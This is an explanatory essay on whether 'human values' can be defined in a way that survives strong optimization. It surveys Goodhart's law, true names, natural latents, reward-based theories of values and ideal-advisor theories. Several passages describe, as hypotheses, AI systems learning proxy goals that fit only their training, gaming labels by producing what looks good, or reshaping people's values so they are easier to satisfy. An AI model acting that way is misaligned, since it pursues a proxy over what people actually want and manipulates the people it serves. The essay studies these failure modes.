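# Whether human values can be defined in a way that survives strong optimization

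## What a robust definition of human values would be

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the ends people want them to pursue. Researchers in the field use "human values" as shorthand for all these ends, including health, company, fairness, amusement and whatever else people care about. One plan would be to write down a definition of human values and have a very capable system bring about whatever the definition ranks highest. The plan works only if the definition still matches what people care about when the system considers possibilities the definition's writers never thought of. Researchers disagree on whether any definition could do this, and some doubt that "human values" refers to anything definite enough to define.

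### Proxies and Goodhart's law

An optimizer is a process that searches for outcomes that score highly on some measure. Natural selection and a company pursuing a sales target are both examples. Optimization pressure is how hard and how widely the process searches. Someone picking the best of ten apartments applies a little, while a program comparing ten billion floor plans, including ones no architect would draw, applies a great deal.

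The measure is often a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for better. Much alignment work assumes that such a function models human preferences well, so that optimizing it would produce the behavior people want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) traces that assumption through the field and cites critics of it from 2018 onward. Under the assumption, the failures researchers worry about are mismatches between the function a system has learned and the one people intended. Since nobody has the intended function, designers work with a proxy, a measure that stands in for what they value.

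Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimizes it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022), in *Why Agent Foundations?*, retells a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, so it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. They switched to rewarding total weight, and it made lumps of steel. Both measures had been reasonable signs of a productive factory until rewards depended on them. The economist Charles Goodhart stated the law in 1975, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits the social scientist Donald Campbell with noticing the same problem independently.

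Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) describes four ways that optimizing a proxy can fail to achieve the goal, with examples from height and basketball. In the regressional kind, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal, so a random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best player, who is shorter. In the extremal kind, very high values of the proxy occur only in unusual circumstances where its usual relationship to the goal fails. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. In the causal kind, someone acts on a proxy that does not cause the goal, like a person who takes up basketball to grow taller. In the adversarial kind, other agents game the proxy to serve their own goals, as when aspiring players lie about their height.

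*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to this grouping because "adversarial" covers too much and the regressional kind hardly seems to be what the original law was about. The objection has some merit, since the kinds differ a lot in how much harm they do. Write V for the true goal and U for the proxy, and suppose U is V plus random noise, where V and the noise follow bell curves centered on zero with the same spread. An option that scores 4 on U then has an average V of only 2, but it is still a better bet than one that scores 3, so the optimizer should keep choosing the highest score.

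Garrabrant's model of the extremal kind has a worse outcome. U and V are again correlated, but only combinations with U² + V² below some large number n are possible. If we draw k combinations at random and keep the one with the highest U, k measures the optimization pressure. Raising k at first improves both U and V. But as k grows without limit, the selected combination approaches the point where U is √n and V is zero, its average value. The correlation is real among ordinary cases, but under enough optimization the limit on possible combinations determines the result instead.

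### True names

Wentworth's essay starts from what he calls the obvious stupid idea for aligning an AI, which is to have people label outcomes as good or bad and then train a system to produce the good ones. He sees two ways this can fail. People sometimes label bad things as good, so the system learns to produce what looks good. Even with perfect labels, the system can learn a goal that matches them only in its training conditions, much as evolution selected humans for reproducing and humans later invented condoms. Either system would seem fine at first but cause problems when it optimizes hard. Many people conclude that Goodhart's law is unavoidable because everything is an imperfect proxy.

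Wentworth thinks this conclusion is wrong and argues against it with an example from secure electronics. Engineers worry that an adversary could learn what a device is doing inside from the radio signals it leaks, and they design it to have zero correlation between the leaked and internal signals. Correlation measures only how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. If the device broadcasts each internal number with a randomly chosen plus or minus sign, the correlation is zero because the positive and negative products cancel out. But each leaked number is still the same size as the internal one, and an adversary who compares their squares will discover this immediately.

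Mutual information is a stricter measure. It gives the amount, in bits, by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values, and p stands for probability. The mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent, meaning that p(x,y) equals p(x) times p(y) for every pair. If the leaked radio signal has zero mutual information with the internal one, no adversary, however clever, can do better than guessing by analyzing the radio signal alone. Wentworth calls such a formulation a "true name", meaning a mathematical statement of a concept that keeps working as intended under a lot of optimization pressure. He argues that zero mutual information is what "no leak" meant all along, and that zero correlation was only a proxy for it.

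Commenters on *Why Agent Foundations?* criticized the example. The strongest objection was that nobody can confirm zero mutual information in a physical device, because that would take infinitely many observations. If two unconnected fair coins are each flipped three times and both land heads, heads, tails, the mutual information calculated from those flips is about 0.92 bits, although the true figure is zero. More flips shrink the error but never rule out a slight dependence. The objector added that the true figure in a real device will not be exactly zero either, because parts that can affect one another at all will be faintly correlated.

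Others granted all of this but replied that zero mutual information is still the right target, even if no one can reach it. An engineer can add lead shielding until the leak falls below a tolerable level, and the definition specifies what to measure. This reply seems right. Sampling error affects correlation too, so it doesn't remove the difference between the two measures. A device with a true correlation of zero may still leak a great deal through a signal, while one with a true mutual information of zero leaks nothing through it. But the objection does show that the right definition doesn't guarantee security. The definition protects a designer who underestimates what an adversary can extract from a known signal, but not one who overlooks a signal entirely, such as the vibration of the casing.

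Another commenter pointed out that the definition can mislead if engineers apply it to too few quantities. Suppose the secret is one random bit, the radio emits a second random bit, and the device's power consumption reveals whether the two are equal. Neither the radio signal nor the power reading alone has any mutual information with the secret, but an adversary who has both can work out the secret with certainty. The formula is still correct, since the engineers should have applied it to everything the adversary could observe at once, but the example is a warning for anyone who hopes to define something much messier than a leak.

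In a separate exchange in the comments, a reader questioned Wentworth's account of what makes something a true name. Wentworth had originally written that the formulation must be sufficiently "precise" to hold up under a lot of optimization pressure. The reader thought precision was beside the point, and that holding up under pressure was closer but still wrong, because robustness follows from having a true name and does not explain what one is. The reader compared this to describing inertia as resistance to people pushing, which mentions only a symptom of inertia. Wentworth changed "precise" to "robust" and mostly agreed with the rest, but added that robustness might still be a sufficient condition. If robustness is a consequence of having a true name, then a formulation that breaks under pressure was not the true name, but one that has survived so far may only have been tested against weak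 optimizers.

The essay therefore proposes another test. Researchers should show, by proof and by experiment, that whatever satisfies the formulation also has the other properties people expect of the concept. The modern notion of force passes this test through its fixed relationship to mass and acceleration. It is less clear how the test would work for human values, because people disagree about which properties to expect. The radio example proves that some intuitive concepts have robust formulations, but it gives no particular reason to think that human values do. Wentworth himself writes of their true name "insofar as such a thing exists".

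### Three questions that people run together

A word's referent is the thing it picks out, and a definition states what that thing is. People in 1665 could tell a hard push from a gentle one and talk about the difference, and their talk had a referent even though Newton had not yet published a definition of force. There are also ways to aim at a referent without defining it, which Wentworth calls pointers. In his example, which again uses nails, a competitive market in which makers have reputations to protect will produce good nails, though nobody in it has written down what makes a nail good.

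The question of whether human values can be defined robustly has three parts. Does "human values" refer to something definite? If so, could anyone write down what it refers to? And must every inexact definition fail when a powerful system maximizes it?

People who think human values are a real pattern in the world, one that many different minds could learn to recognize, hold that the term "human values" refers to something. So do people who identify a person's values with what that person would want under improved conditions, such as full information, provided that improving the conditions leads to a single answer. Among those who disagree, some argue that human behavior fits many different sets of values equally well, so an interpreter has to choose among them. Others hold that people form their preferences on the spot, in response to how a choice is presented. People who regard values as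 vague or plural tend to think there are facts about the clear cases but not about many of the hard ones.

Someone can believe that "human values" has a referent without believing that it can be written down. Defenders of the real-pattern view hope for a definition eventually and would settle for a good pointer in the meantime. Defenders of idealization mostly give up on listing values and try to specify the process of reflection that would reveal them. A skeptic can accept the referent and still think that it contains a lifetime of learned detail for each person, too much for any compact formula. Even an exact definition might be of no use to an optimizer. Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly chosen computer program eventually halts, is exactly defined, but no program can compute all its digits. For those who deny that there is a unique referent, anyone can write a definition,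 but it would record a decision rather than a discovery.

People who believe in a definite referent disagree on the question about near misses. Many also believe that value is fragile, so a definition with one ingredient missing could lead to a terrible outcome. Others reply that a proxy that stays close to true value everywhere can lose only a little of it. Those who deny the referent tend to reject the question as stated, since nothing can fall short of a standard that does not exist, but they still need to explain what went wrong at the nail factory.

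Keeping the questions separate prevents some bad inferences. The lack of a satisfactory definition of human values doesn't show that there is nothing to define, since force also lacked one for most of history. Even if "human values" refers to something definite, we may not be able to define it. Someone could also believe that human values are real, that nobody will ever write them down, and that a decent approximation would be enough.

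### One person's values, humanity's values, and goodness

The term "human values" is also ambiguous. It can mean what one person values, what humanity as a whole values, or what is morally good, and defining one of these does not necessarily define the others.

Fully defining each person's values would not be enough to define humanity's. If one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority preference is then circular, a result known since Condorcet in the eighteenth century. Combining many people's values into one ranking requires some further rule, but different rules give different rankings, and people also have views about which rule to use.

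*Human Values ≠ Goodness* (Wentworth, 2025) distinguishes a person's values from goodness. Wentworth proposes that people's values are roughly the things they yearn for when they imagine them, such as a great night of dancing or a working theory of minds. He uses "goodness" to mean the messages people pass around about what others should value, such as "share your toys", "respect your elders" and "don't steal". The two overlap, most of all in love for other people, but they also conflict. For example, societies told gay men that their attraction was wrong, which produced shame without changing the attraction. Wentworth adds that nobody really knows what human values are, or "even whether they're A Thing at all".

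Commenters on the essay objected to both halves of this proposal. One reader counted helping sick friends among his considered values but reported that buying their groceries mostly felt annoying. If values are yearnings, helping sick friends would not be one of his values, which seems wrong. Many philosophers would also reject the account of goodness, because they think moral goodness doesn't depend on what anyone teaches. The researcher Wei Dai gave the example of a sadist who enjoys torturing animals but whose whole society has taught him not to. Dai observed that, on Wentworth's account, torture would be among this man's values and the prohibition would belong only to goodness. Wentworth answered that the man would have practical reasons to refrain, such as wanting to keep his friends. He also accepted that in a world where almost everyone enjoyed torturing animals, people would be right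 to do it by the standard of their own values. A definition could therefore be fully robust and faithful to the person it describes, yet still direct an optimizer toward cruelty.

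## The view that human values are a real pattern

People contradict themselves about what they value, and some questions about what a person wants seem to have no answer. Anyone who thinks "human values" still refers to something definite has to explain how that is possible. John Wentworth has developed one of the most detailed explanations, much of it with David Lorell. He argues that a word can refer to a pattern precisely even if nobody can say whether certain things belong to it, and that a person's values are probably such a pattern.

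### Exact concepts with unclear edges

Wentworth's usual example is the concept of a tree. A skeptic in an online discussion asked him whether an acorn is a tree, then about a seedling, an acorn sprouting in a plastic bag, a dead tree lying on the ground and a log with its bark stripped off. The answers probably vary between cultures, and one person's might change from day to day. The skeptic concluded that an AI looking for the one true definition of trees would soon run into trouble.

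Wentworth replied that these were the wrong questions. He compared the concept of a tree to a cluster in a set of data, which a statistician might model as a bell curve with a mean of 3.55 and a variance of 2.08. Suppose a second cluster of the same size and spread has a mean of 9.55. A point at 6.55 is exactly halfway between the two, so its position doesn't indicate which cluster it belongs to. With ten thousand points from the first cluster, the statistician could describe that cluster very precisely, locating its mean to within about 0.03, and still be unable to classify the point at 6.55. Wentworth thinks that "tree" similarly picks out a definite model of how trees look, grow and behave, and that logs are unclear cases because they fit the model only partly. He likewise says that if a question about what someone wants has no clear answer, an exact account of that person's values should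 leave it unclear.

The concept of a tree helps people make predictions, which suggests that there is a real pattern behind the word. Someone who cuts up a few logs learns things that are also true of living trees. The skeptic suggested that "tree" might have several meanings, one that includes saplings and another that includes logs, depending on the context. Wentworth answered that a person with two unconnected concepts could not learn about saplings by examining logs. He also pointed out that small children learn a new word from a handful of examples, far too few to single out trees from every possible grouping of objects, so they must have grouped the objects already. And if two people in identical rooms point to the same thing when asked for "the tree", the pattern is probably there. Wentworth admits that values are too abstract for the pointing test but thinks there is plenty of similar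 evidence, such as that people discuss what others want and generally understand one another.

This is a good answer to the objection about borderline cases. It does less to show that values exist as a pattern, because people also understood one another when they talked about witches. The skeptic made the related point that the brain can form a label without first finding anything for it to refer to, and added that matching a label to a pattern requires an arbitrary choice of method. Borderline cases also matter more in optimization than in botany. A system designed to produce as many trees as possible might fill warehouses with acorns sprouting in plastic bags, since those are the easiest things to produce that might count as trees. Even if the system had an exact model of trees that classed the acorns as doubtful, someone would still have to design it to avoid doubtful cases.

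### How the pattern could fail to exist

In *What Is the Alignment Problem?*, Wentworth (2025) treats whether the pattern exists as an empirical question. The paper gives the example of a farmer who wants his newest hen to be third in the flock's pecking order. The wish makes sense because hens in a flock form a nearly straight ranking. If one hen pecked a second, the second pecked a third and the third pecked the first, none of them would have a rank, and the farmer's wish would have no definite meaning. Such circles happen to be rare among hens, but they could have been common.

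His other example is a worker who sorts objects into "bleggs", which are mostly blue and furry, and "rubes", which are mostly red and bare. A few bleggs are purple or even red, and a few rubes have fur. The job still makes sense as long as the objects form two clusters with few cases in between. If they formed one continuous cloud, the worker could pick some shade of purple as the cutoff, but the cutoff would be arbitrary and probably wouldn't help predict anything else about the objects.

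Wentworth adds that a pattern does not stop existing when somebody finds a more detailed theory. Physicists can describe a gas molecule by molecule, and it still has a temperature. So a complete account of a person's neurons would not show that the person has no values. But he accepts that if his model of how people come to have values is not even approximately right, it probably makes no sense to talk about a person's values as he uses the term. The farmer would be in a similar position if his hens had no pecking order. He could try to make them form one, or work out why he had wanted the new hen to be third and pursue that instead.

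He does not think people should wait for rigorous studies before relying on the concept of human values. Fifteenth-century farmers understood pecking orders before anyone measured them, and they would have known less about hens had they dismissed the idea as unscientific. But experience has corrected intuitions about values much less, because nobody can watch a value the way farmers could watch one hen peck another.

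### Natural latents

Even if a pattern exists, another mind might describe the same world without any concept that corresponds to it. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous by arguing that two theories can make all the same predictions with completely different internal workings. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when one mind can be sure its concept translates into another's.

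They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and assign the same probability to every combination of observations. Each agent explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity in the agent's model that the agent does not directly observe. For example, a coin's bias is a latent variable because people see only how the coin lands. Alice's latent variable, written Λ, is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

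The first condition is mediation. Once Alice knows Λ, learning X₁ gives her no further information about X₂:

P(x₁, x₂ | Λ) = P(x₁ | Λ) P(x₂ | Λ)

The second is redundancy, which requires that either part of the world is enough on its own to work out Λ:

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

H is entropy, here the number of bits of uncertainty about Λ that remain after learning one of the two observations. In the exact case, ε is zero. For example, if two separated chunks of gas are in equilibrium, measuring either one gives the temperature of both. Given the temperature, the detailed motion of the molecules in one chunk gives no further information about the motion in the other.

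The main theorem is that any variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂ determines every variable that is redundant across them. The exact case has a short proof. Let M be the mediator and R the redundant variable, and suppose someone learns the value of M. X₁ and X₂ are now independent. But anyone can calculate R from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two calculations always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither of them varies. So once M is known there is only one value that R can have, which means that M determines R. When the conditions hold approximately, the leftover uncertainty has a limit:

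H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Here ε_med and ε_red are the errors in the two conditions.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's latent is a mediator by assumption, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. Alice's concept can therefore be translated into Bob's terms even if he has never thought of it, because his own concept contains all the information in it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob is free to use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ trivially accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if X₁ determines it. Bob could equally have used X₂, so X₂ must determine it too, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

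The paper works through an example with a biased coin. Carol thinks every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and records the median, which shows whether most of the flips landed heads. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator, because the flips are independent once the bias is known. The median of the first batch is the redundant variable, because it can be computed from the first batch and nearly always matches the median of the second, unless the coin is close to fair.

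To find the error, Wentworth and Lorell calculate the average uncertainty about the first batch's median for someone who sees only the second batch, which is 0.058 bits. A rough estimate gives a similar figure. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so only about 6% of the possible biases are close enough to one half to leave any doubt, and in those cases the doubt is about one bit. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the median, compared with one bit before learning anything. Calculating this uncertainty directly gives about 0.04 bits, well within the limit.

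Now suppose Bob has no concept of bias and thinks only about how far the coin's center of mass is from its middle. If that distance explains the connection between the two batches, Bob has the information to predict Carol's median just as reliably. The median is not itself a natural latent, though, because it leaves part of the connection unexplained. Most of the first batch landed heads whether Carol saw 950 heads or 550, but she will expect more heads in the second batch if she saw 950.

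The theorem has demanding assumptions. Alice and Bob must already agree in their predictions and divide the world into the same two parts, and Bob's concept must fully explain the connection between those parts. A natural latent must also exist, and many pairs of observations don't have one. The guarantee covers only what information Bob's concept contains, so Bob may find it very hard to extract Alice's concept from his own. Wentworth and Lorell expect minds with limited capacity to favor natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that fully explains that connection. They offer this as an intuition and leave it to experiments to show whether different learners form the same concepts.

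The paper never mentions values, and it isn't obvious how to apply the theorem to them. Suppose X₁ is everything a person finds rewarding this year and X₂ is everything they will find rewarding in ten years. A natural latent would have to explain all the connections between the two, which come from the person's values but also from their income, their native language and their bad back. So even if a natural latent existed, it would contain much more than values, and someone would have to separate the values from the rest.

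### Values as the source of a person's rewards

Wentworth and Lorell have a separate account of what values are. It starts from the fact that people often say they thought they wanted something but were disappointed when they tried it. People who say this are admitting a mistake about their own values, which suggests that there is something to be mistaken about. In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) ask where people could get evidence about their values, given that facts about how the world is do not show how it should be. Their answer is reward, meaning the brain's own signals, such as enjoyment and disgust.

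They illustrate this with escamoles, a Mexican dish. Someone tries it, enjoys it and concludes that it is good. They then learn that escamoles are ant larvae, feel disgusted and lower their estimate of the dish's value. When a friend mentions that escamoles are very healthy, they raise the estimate again without any new reward, because they already value health. They then reflect that people have a built-in aversion to putting insects in their mouths. They would have felt the disgust whatever they valued, so they treat it as weak evidence and partly ignore it. Scientists reason the same way when they discover that a surprising reading came from a faulty instrument.

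*We Don't Know Our Own Values* leaves open what the rewards are evidence of. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, answer with the example of a squirgle, an invented object in a computer-generated video. No squirgle exists outside the video, but a viewer can recognize it from one moment to the next, predict that a shiny spot will still be there later, and discover a scratch that had been visible all along. The squirgle is real to the extent that the images are easiest to describe as many views of one object. They propose that a person's values are likewise real to the extent that the person's reward signals are easiest to describe as the output of one consistent way of valuing things.

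One way to make this precise is to count bits. Let R be a record of someone's rewards and V a possible set of values. Describing the record by means of V takes

L(V) + L(R | V)

bits, where L(V) is the length of the description of the values and L(R | V) is the length of whatever they leave unexplained. The best V is the one with the lowest total. Unlike what people say they want or what they choose, both of which Wentworth and Lorell regard as useful but imperfect signs of values, this is something a person could be wrong about for years.

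The account also separates a change in someone's values from a change in their beliefs about their values. Suppose that one set of values takes 500 bits to describe and leaves 2,000 bits of a person's rewards unexplained. If two sets, one for before the age of thirty and one for after, take 900 bits and leave only 1,200 unexplained, the total falls from 2,500 to 2,100, and the person's values changed at thirty. If the second set adds more bits to the description than it removes from the unexplained rewards, the values stayed the same. Wentworth and Lorell think that aging and pregnancy can change values, because they alter the body's rewards over a long period. Someone who wants power may discover that they are reluctant to trample on others to get it. If they would have felt the same reluctance at any earlier time, only their beliefs about their values have changed.

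One commenter pointed out that rats dislike very salty food but come to like it when their bodies lack salt. It seems wrong to say that their values have reversed, since they plausibly valued a healthy balance of salt all along. The authors replied that their test already gives this result, provided that a single value for balance describes the rewards more briefly than two opposite attitudes to salt. The authors treat a drug rush much like the disgust at ant larvae. If half of a television screen turns blue, viewers blame the television rather than concluding that half the squirgle has turned into a blue square. Likewise, a person who knows what drugs do can blame the drug for the rush.

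Another commenter argued that "real" was misleading, because an idea can help predict experience without matching anything in the physical world. Wentworth and Lorell's view is compatible with this. In their reply, they gave the example of a gas's temperature, which remains very slightly uncertain in a Bayesian model even to someone who knows the speed of every molecule. Similarly, a complete description of someone's brain might leave a little uncertainty about their values.

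All this depends on rewards compressing well in this way, which nobody has established. If they don't, the view's proponents concede, the skeptic would be "entirely correct". They report no measurements of anyone's rewards. Even if rewards do compress, several descriptions could be almost equally short, as Wentworth acknowledges elsewhere. Two sets of values might fit all of a person's past rewards equally well but differ on whether a simulated friend is as good as a real one, and a powerful optimizer would be far more likely than the person to create situations where that difference matters.

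### Sotala's definition

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) also tries to define values through reward. The paper first argues that values can't simply be the preferences that a person's choices show. In one psychological test, small children point at one of two trays and then receive the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the larger pile even though they understand the rule. An observer who looked only at their choices would conclude that they want fewer treats.

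Choices also reveal little about what people would want in new circumstances. American law once held that a landowner controlled the air above the land to an indefinite height. When airplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed. Sotala suggests that this seemed reasonable because landowners lost little that mattered to them while everyone gained a new way to travel. Nobody could have worked this out from people's preference for the old rule without knowing the reasons for it.

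Sotala's own definition comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn to get as much reward as possible. The theory distinguishes reward from value. The value of a situation is the total reward that an agent can expect to receive from then on:

v(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here s is the situation, each r is a later reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. A strong position in a chess game has a high value even though nobody has won yet. Sotala proposes that the brain forms concepts by grouping situations that have led to reward, and that people come to value these concepts for their own sake. On this view, human values are concepts with good or bad feelings attached, and the feelings are at least part of how the brain records the value function. The feelings depend on context, as they do for the rats that lack salt.

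Both accounts begin with reward, but Sotala identifies values with the associations that rewards leave behind, while Wentworth and Lorell identify them with the hidden source that best explains the rewards. The accounts differ, for example, on a person who would love sailing but has never tried it or thought about it. According to Wentworth and Lorell, this person may already value sailing without knowing it. On Sotala's definition, the person does not value sailing until something makes the idea of it feel pleasant. Sotala also gives the example of a person who is assaulted on a street and becomes afraid to walk there. Sotala counts the fear as part of how the person now values that street. Wentworth and Lorell could treat it as a mistaken estimate of how bad the street is, which the person may later correct.

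The two accounts also differ about what would happen if rewards stopped. A commenter on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* imagined a person who loses all reward signals but receives a device that can program new ones. The person would probably try to restore the old rewards, using their values to choose them, which seems to show that the values were never simply a matter of reward. Wentworth and Lorell compared this to a company that loses its main database and restores the data from temporary copies. The database is still normally the authoritative record. Sotala has less trouble with the case because he defines values as intrinsic if they survive the loss of the reward that created them.

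Sotala's definition treats values as real features of a mind, but he sees no theoretical reason why a person's values should produce a consistent ranking of outcomes, so an optimizer might not be able to use them to rank every outcome. People may settle conflicts between their values by thinking through one dilemma after another, and the order could affect where they end up, so there may be no single correct final set. He focuses on what people like and sets aside what they want without liking, such as a compulsion, but he describes this choice as a conjecture. He also says that his framework cannot yet make new predictions and does not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires.

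### Rewards that other people instilled

Much of what a person finds rewarding depends on their upbringing. One reader of *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* imagined growing up among children with a puritan work ethic and coming to find dutiful work rewarding. The same child might have come to love intellectual challenges if their parents had encouraged puzzles and discouraged drudgery. It is hard to say which set of rewards would reveal the child's real values.

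Wentworth answered this objection later, in the discussion of *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, the essay that separates what a person yearns for from what society teaches people to value. He treats yearning as a measure of values rather than as the thing valued. People mostly value things in the world, such as a night of dancing, rather than the feelings those things produce. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that the essay overlooks norms people have absorbed so thoroughly that they yearn to follow them. His example was a twelve-year-old girl who loves crop tops with giant sweatpants because older teenagers and celebrities wear them, and who would feel insulted if told she was only copying.

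Wentworth replied that the outfit is part of her values if it appeals to her in its own right, wherever she got the idea. If she is drawn to it out of social anxiety or a wish to be liked, the outfit is not one of her values, although being liked may be. Wei Dai raised the harder case of communists who yearned for communism so much that they endured torture for it. Wentworth accepted that an idea can become part of someone's actual values in this way. He compared this to taking heroin, which most people want to avoid given their present values. But he thinks that once a person's values have changed, they have no particular reason to change them back.

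This answer still gives "values" a definite referent, since a person's values at any time are whatever explains the rewards the person gets then. It also means that values can be changed from outside, which is dangerous if a powerful optimizer is trying to satisfy them, because making people want what they already have could be much easier than giving them what they want. A definition would therefore have to specify whose values count and at what time, and Wentworth's view suggests using the values people have before anyone tampers with them. Sotala similarly proposes that a system considering whether to rewrite someone's mind should ask whether the person would approve of the change by their existing values. But he would allow it to nudge people toward values that are easier to satisfy, as long as they consent by their existing standards.

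Another commenter argued that Wentworth had distinguished values from goodness badly. Wentworth identifies values by how they feel and goodness by where it comes from, which the commenter compared to dividing computers into laptops and machines that run Unix. Many values fall into both groups, since people learn them from others and also feel them strongly. Wentworth concedes most of this in his replies. He is left with a distinction between values that people feel and rules that they follow without feeling anything, which is clearer but no longer depends on whether the source is social. He also warns against discarding the rules, because a person who ignores them and follows every passing desire is likely to end up broke, friendless or in prison, and so to satisfy fewer of their own values in the long run.

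### Urges that people disown

Byrnes's second objection is that Wentworth and Lorell have described desires, not values. In the comments on *What Is the Alignment Problem?*, he gives the example of someone who stays in bed after the alarm and will probably miss the train. The pillow feels wonderful, but if asked, the person would say that lying there doesn't accord with their values. Byrnes thinks people call something a value only when they are attracted both to the thing itself and to the idea of being a person who pursues it. The person in bed lacks the second attraction.

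Wentworth agreed that this kind of self-reflection is central to values but thought his account could explain it. People's models of the world include themselves, so they can get one reward from a warm bed and a different one from the thought of lying in it. When the two rewards conflict, a person has reason to suspect that something is distorting one of them, such as a drug or a bad influence among friends. He was less willing to exclude minor desires. He argued that if someone's nose itches, an AI that shares the person's values should make sure the nose gets scratched, other things being equal.

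Byrnes replied that he would be equally happy for the AI to stop the itch, but not for it to deal with his wish to have children by removing the wish. This seems a good test of the difference. Removing the desire is an acceptable way to deal with an itch, but it would be a disastrous way to deal with love or curiosity. A definition that treated all sources of reward alike would give an optimizer no basis for distinguishing these cases.

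Byrnes also doubts that people disown urges because they have discovered a fault in their rewards. Some drug users say they love the drug and mean it. Others disown the craving, but perhaps only because the people around them disapprove, in which case they came up with the explanation about faulty signals afterward. A commenter on *Human Values ≠ Goodness* made a related criticism, comparing a heroin addict with a gay man in a society that condemns homosexuality. Both have strong yearnings that other people condemn, and both may wish to be rid of them. The commenter thinks the addict is right about what he wants to want and the gay man is mistaken, and that Wentworth's framework cannot explain the difference.

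Wentworth and Lorell have a partial answer. Heroin is a known outside cause of the addict's craving, and there is no comparable cause to explain away the gay man's attraction. But this answer works best for the first few doses. After years of addiction, craving may be the most regular feature of a person's rewards, and the shortest description of those rewards may well include heroin as something the person values. Wentworth has said that people can use drugs to overwrite their values. If long-term addiction does this, a system faithful to the addict's current values would give him heroin, which most people would consider a failure of the definition.

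*The Ambiguity of "Human Values" Is a Feature, Not a Bug* (Wentworth, 2025) concedes that Byrnes's arguments are fairly compelling and that the account isn't fully right yet. The essay replies to *Don't Use the Phrase "Human Values"*, which urges people to say exactly whose preferences they mean, and whether before or after reflection. Wentworth prefers to keep the vague term. He finds that naming a specific target for AI prompts newcomers to argue for their own favorite, when the harder technical problem is how to point a mind at any target at all. He also thinks there is something in people's minds that is neither preferences nor morals nor emotions, and he uses "human values" as a placeholder for it until he understands it better. Scientists often need such placeholders, but a placeholder isn't defined well enough for an optimizer to maximize.

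### Values and the things people value

Supporters of this view sometimes describe human values as a natural abstraction, a high-level concept that many different learners would form because of how the world is structured. Wentworth thinks the things people value, such as trees and friends, are natural abstractions, but he is agnostic about whether the values themselves are. He has said that one of his earlier essays didn't make this distinction clear. He suspects that niceness and cooperation are more likely to be natural abstractions than human values as a whole, but he isn't confident, and he allows that they may be natural only in a world populated mainly by human minds.

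A third position lies between the two claims. In a discussion with Wentworth, another researcher pointed out that most alien civilizations would probably have the concept of a sphere, while hardly any would think of the shape of a human body, though aliens who dealt with humans regularly would soon need a concept of it. Human values may be similar, in that few minds would invent them independently but any mind that had to predict people would learn to represent them. The same researcher expected there to be several valid ways to say what a given person values, and hoped there would not be many.

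The weaker claim is easier to believe, because people care about things like forests and friendships, not particular arrangements of atoms. If these concepts are natural latents, then a very different mind could learn what people are talking about. But this would not be enough to define anyone's values, because two people with exactly the same concepts of company and solitude can differ in which they prefer. An AI could understand both concepts perfectly and still not know which one a particular person prefers.

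## The view that values are what people would want after ideal reflection

Some philosophers and AI researchers define a person's values as what that person would want under improved conditions, such as full information and plenty of time to think. Philosophers call this idealization. The reason for idealizing is that people give poor answers about what they prefer when they don't know what an option is like or haven't thought about it for long. The definition specifies a procedure that determines the person's values, so whoever writes it doesn't need to know in advance whether, for example, the person would value solitude.

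### Ideal advisors

Suppose someone wants to drink from a glass because they think it contains water, but it contains bleach. They would lose the desire if they knew what was in the glass. So perhaps something is good for a person if they would want it with full information. Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88 (2013) describe a problem with this simple version in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. A person who wants to see a movie has a reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of that person would already know and wouldn't want to look it up.

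The philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by treating the informed self as an advisor. On his account, something is good for a person if a version of them who was fully and vividly informed, and made no errors of reasoning, would want the actual person to want it. The informed moviegoer doesn't need the schedule but would want their uninformed self to check it.

David Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) gives a more general formula, in which values are all and only the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions for judging them. Lewis takes valuing a thing to mean wanting to want it, so an addict who wishes the craving away doesn't value the drug. His ideal conditions require imagining the thing with complete accuracy, but not knowing every fact. He also asks who "we" are, since people might value different things even under ideal conditions, and the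 formula would then give no single answer for everyone. Andy Egan's *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (2012) calls this possible disagreement a recurring problem for theories of this type.

For both Railton and Lewis, the ideal self's attitudes make something valuable to the person, and the ideal self is not an expert reporting on some separate fact. They find a person's values in responses the person may never have, whereas Wentworth and Lorell look for them in the source of the rewards the person actually gets.

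### Coherent extrapolated volition

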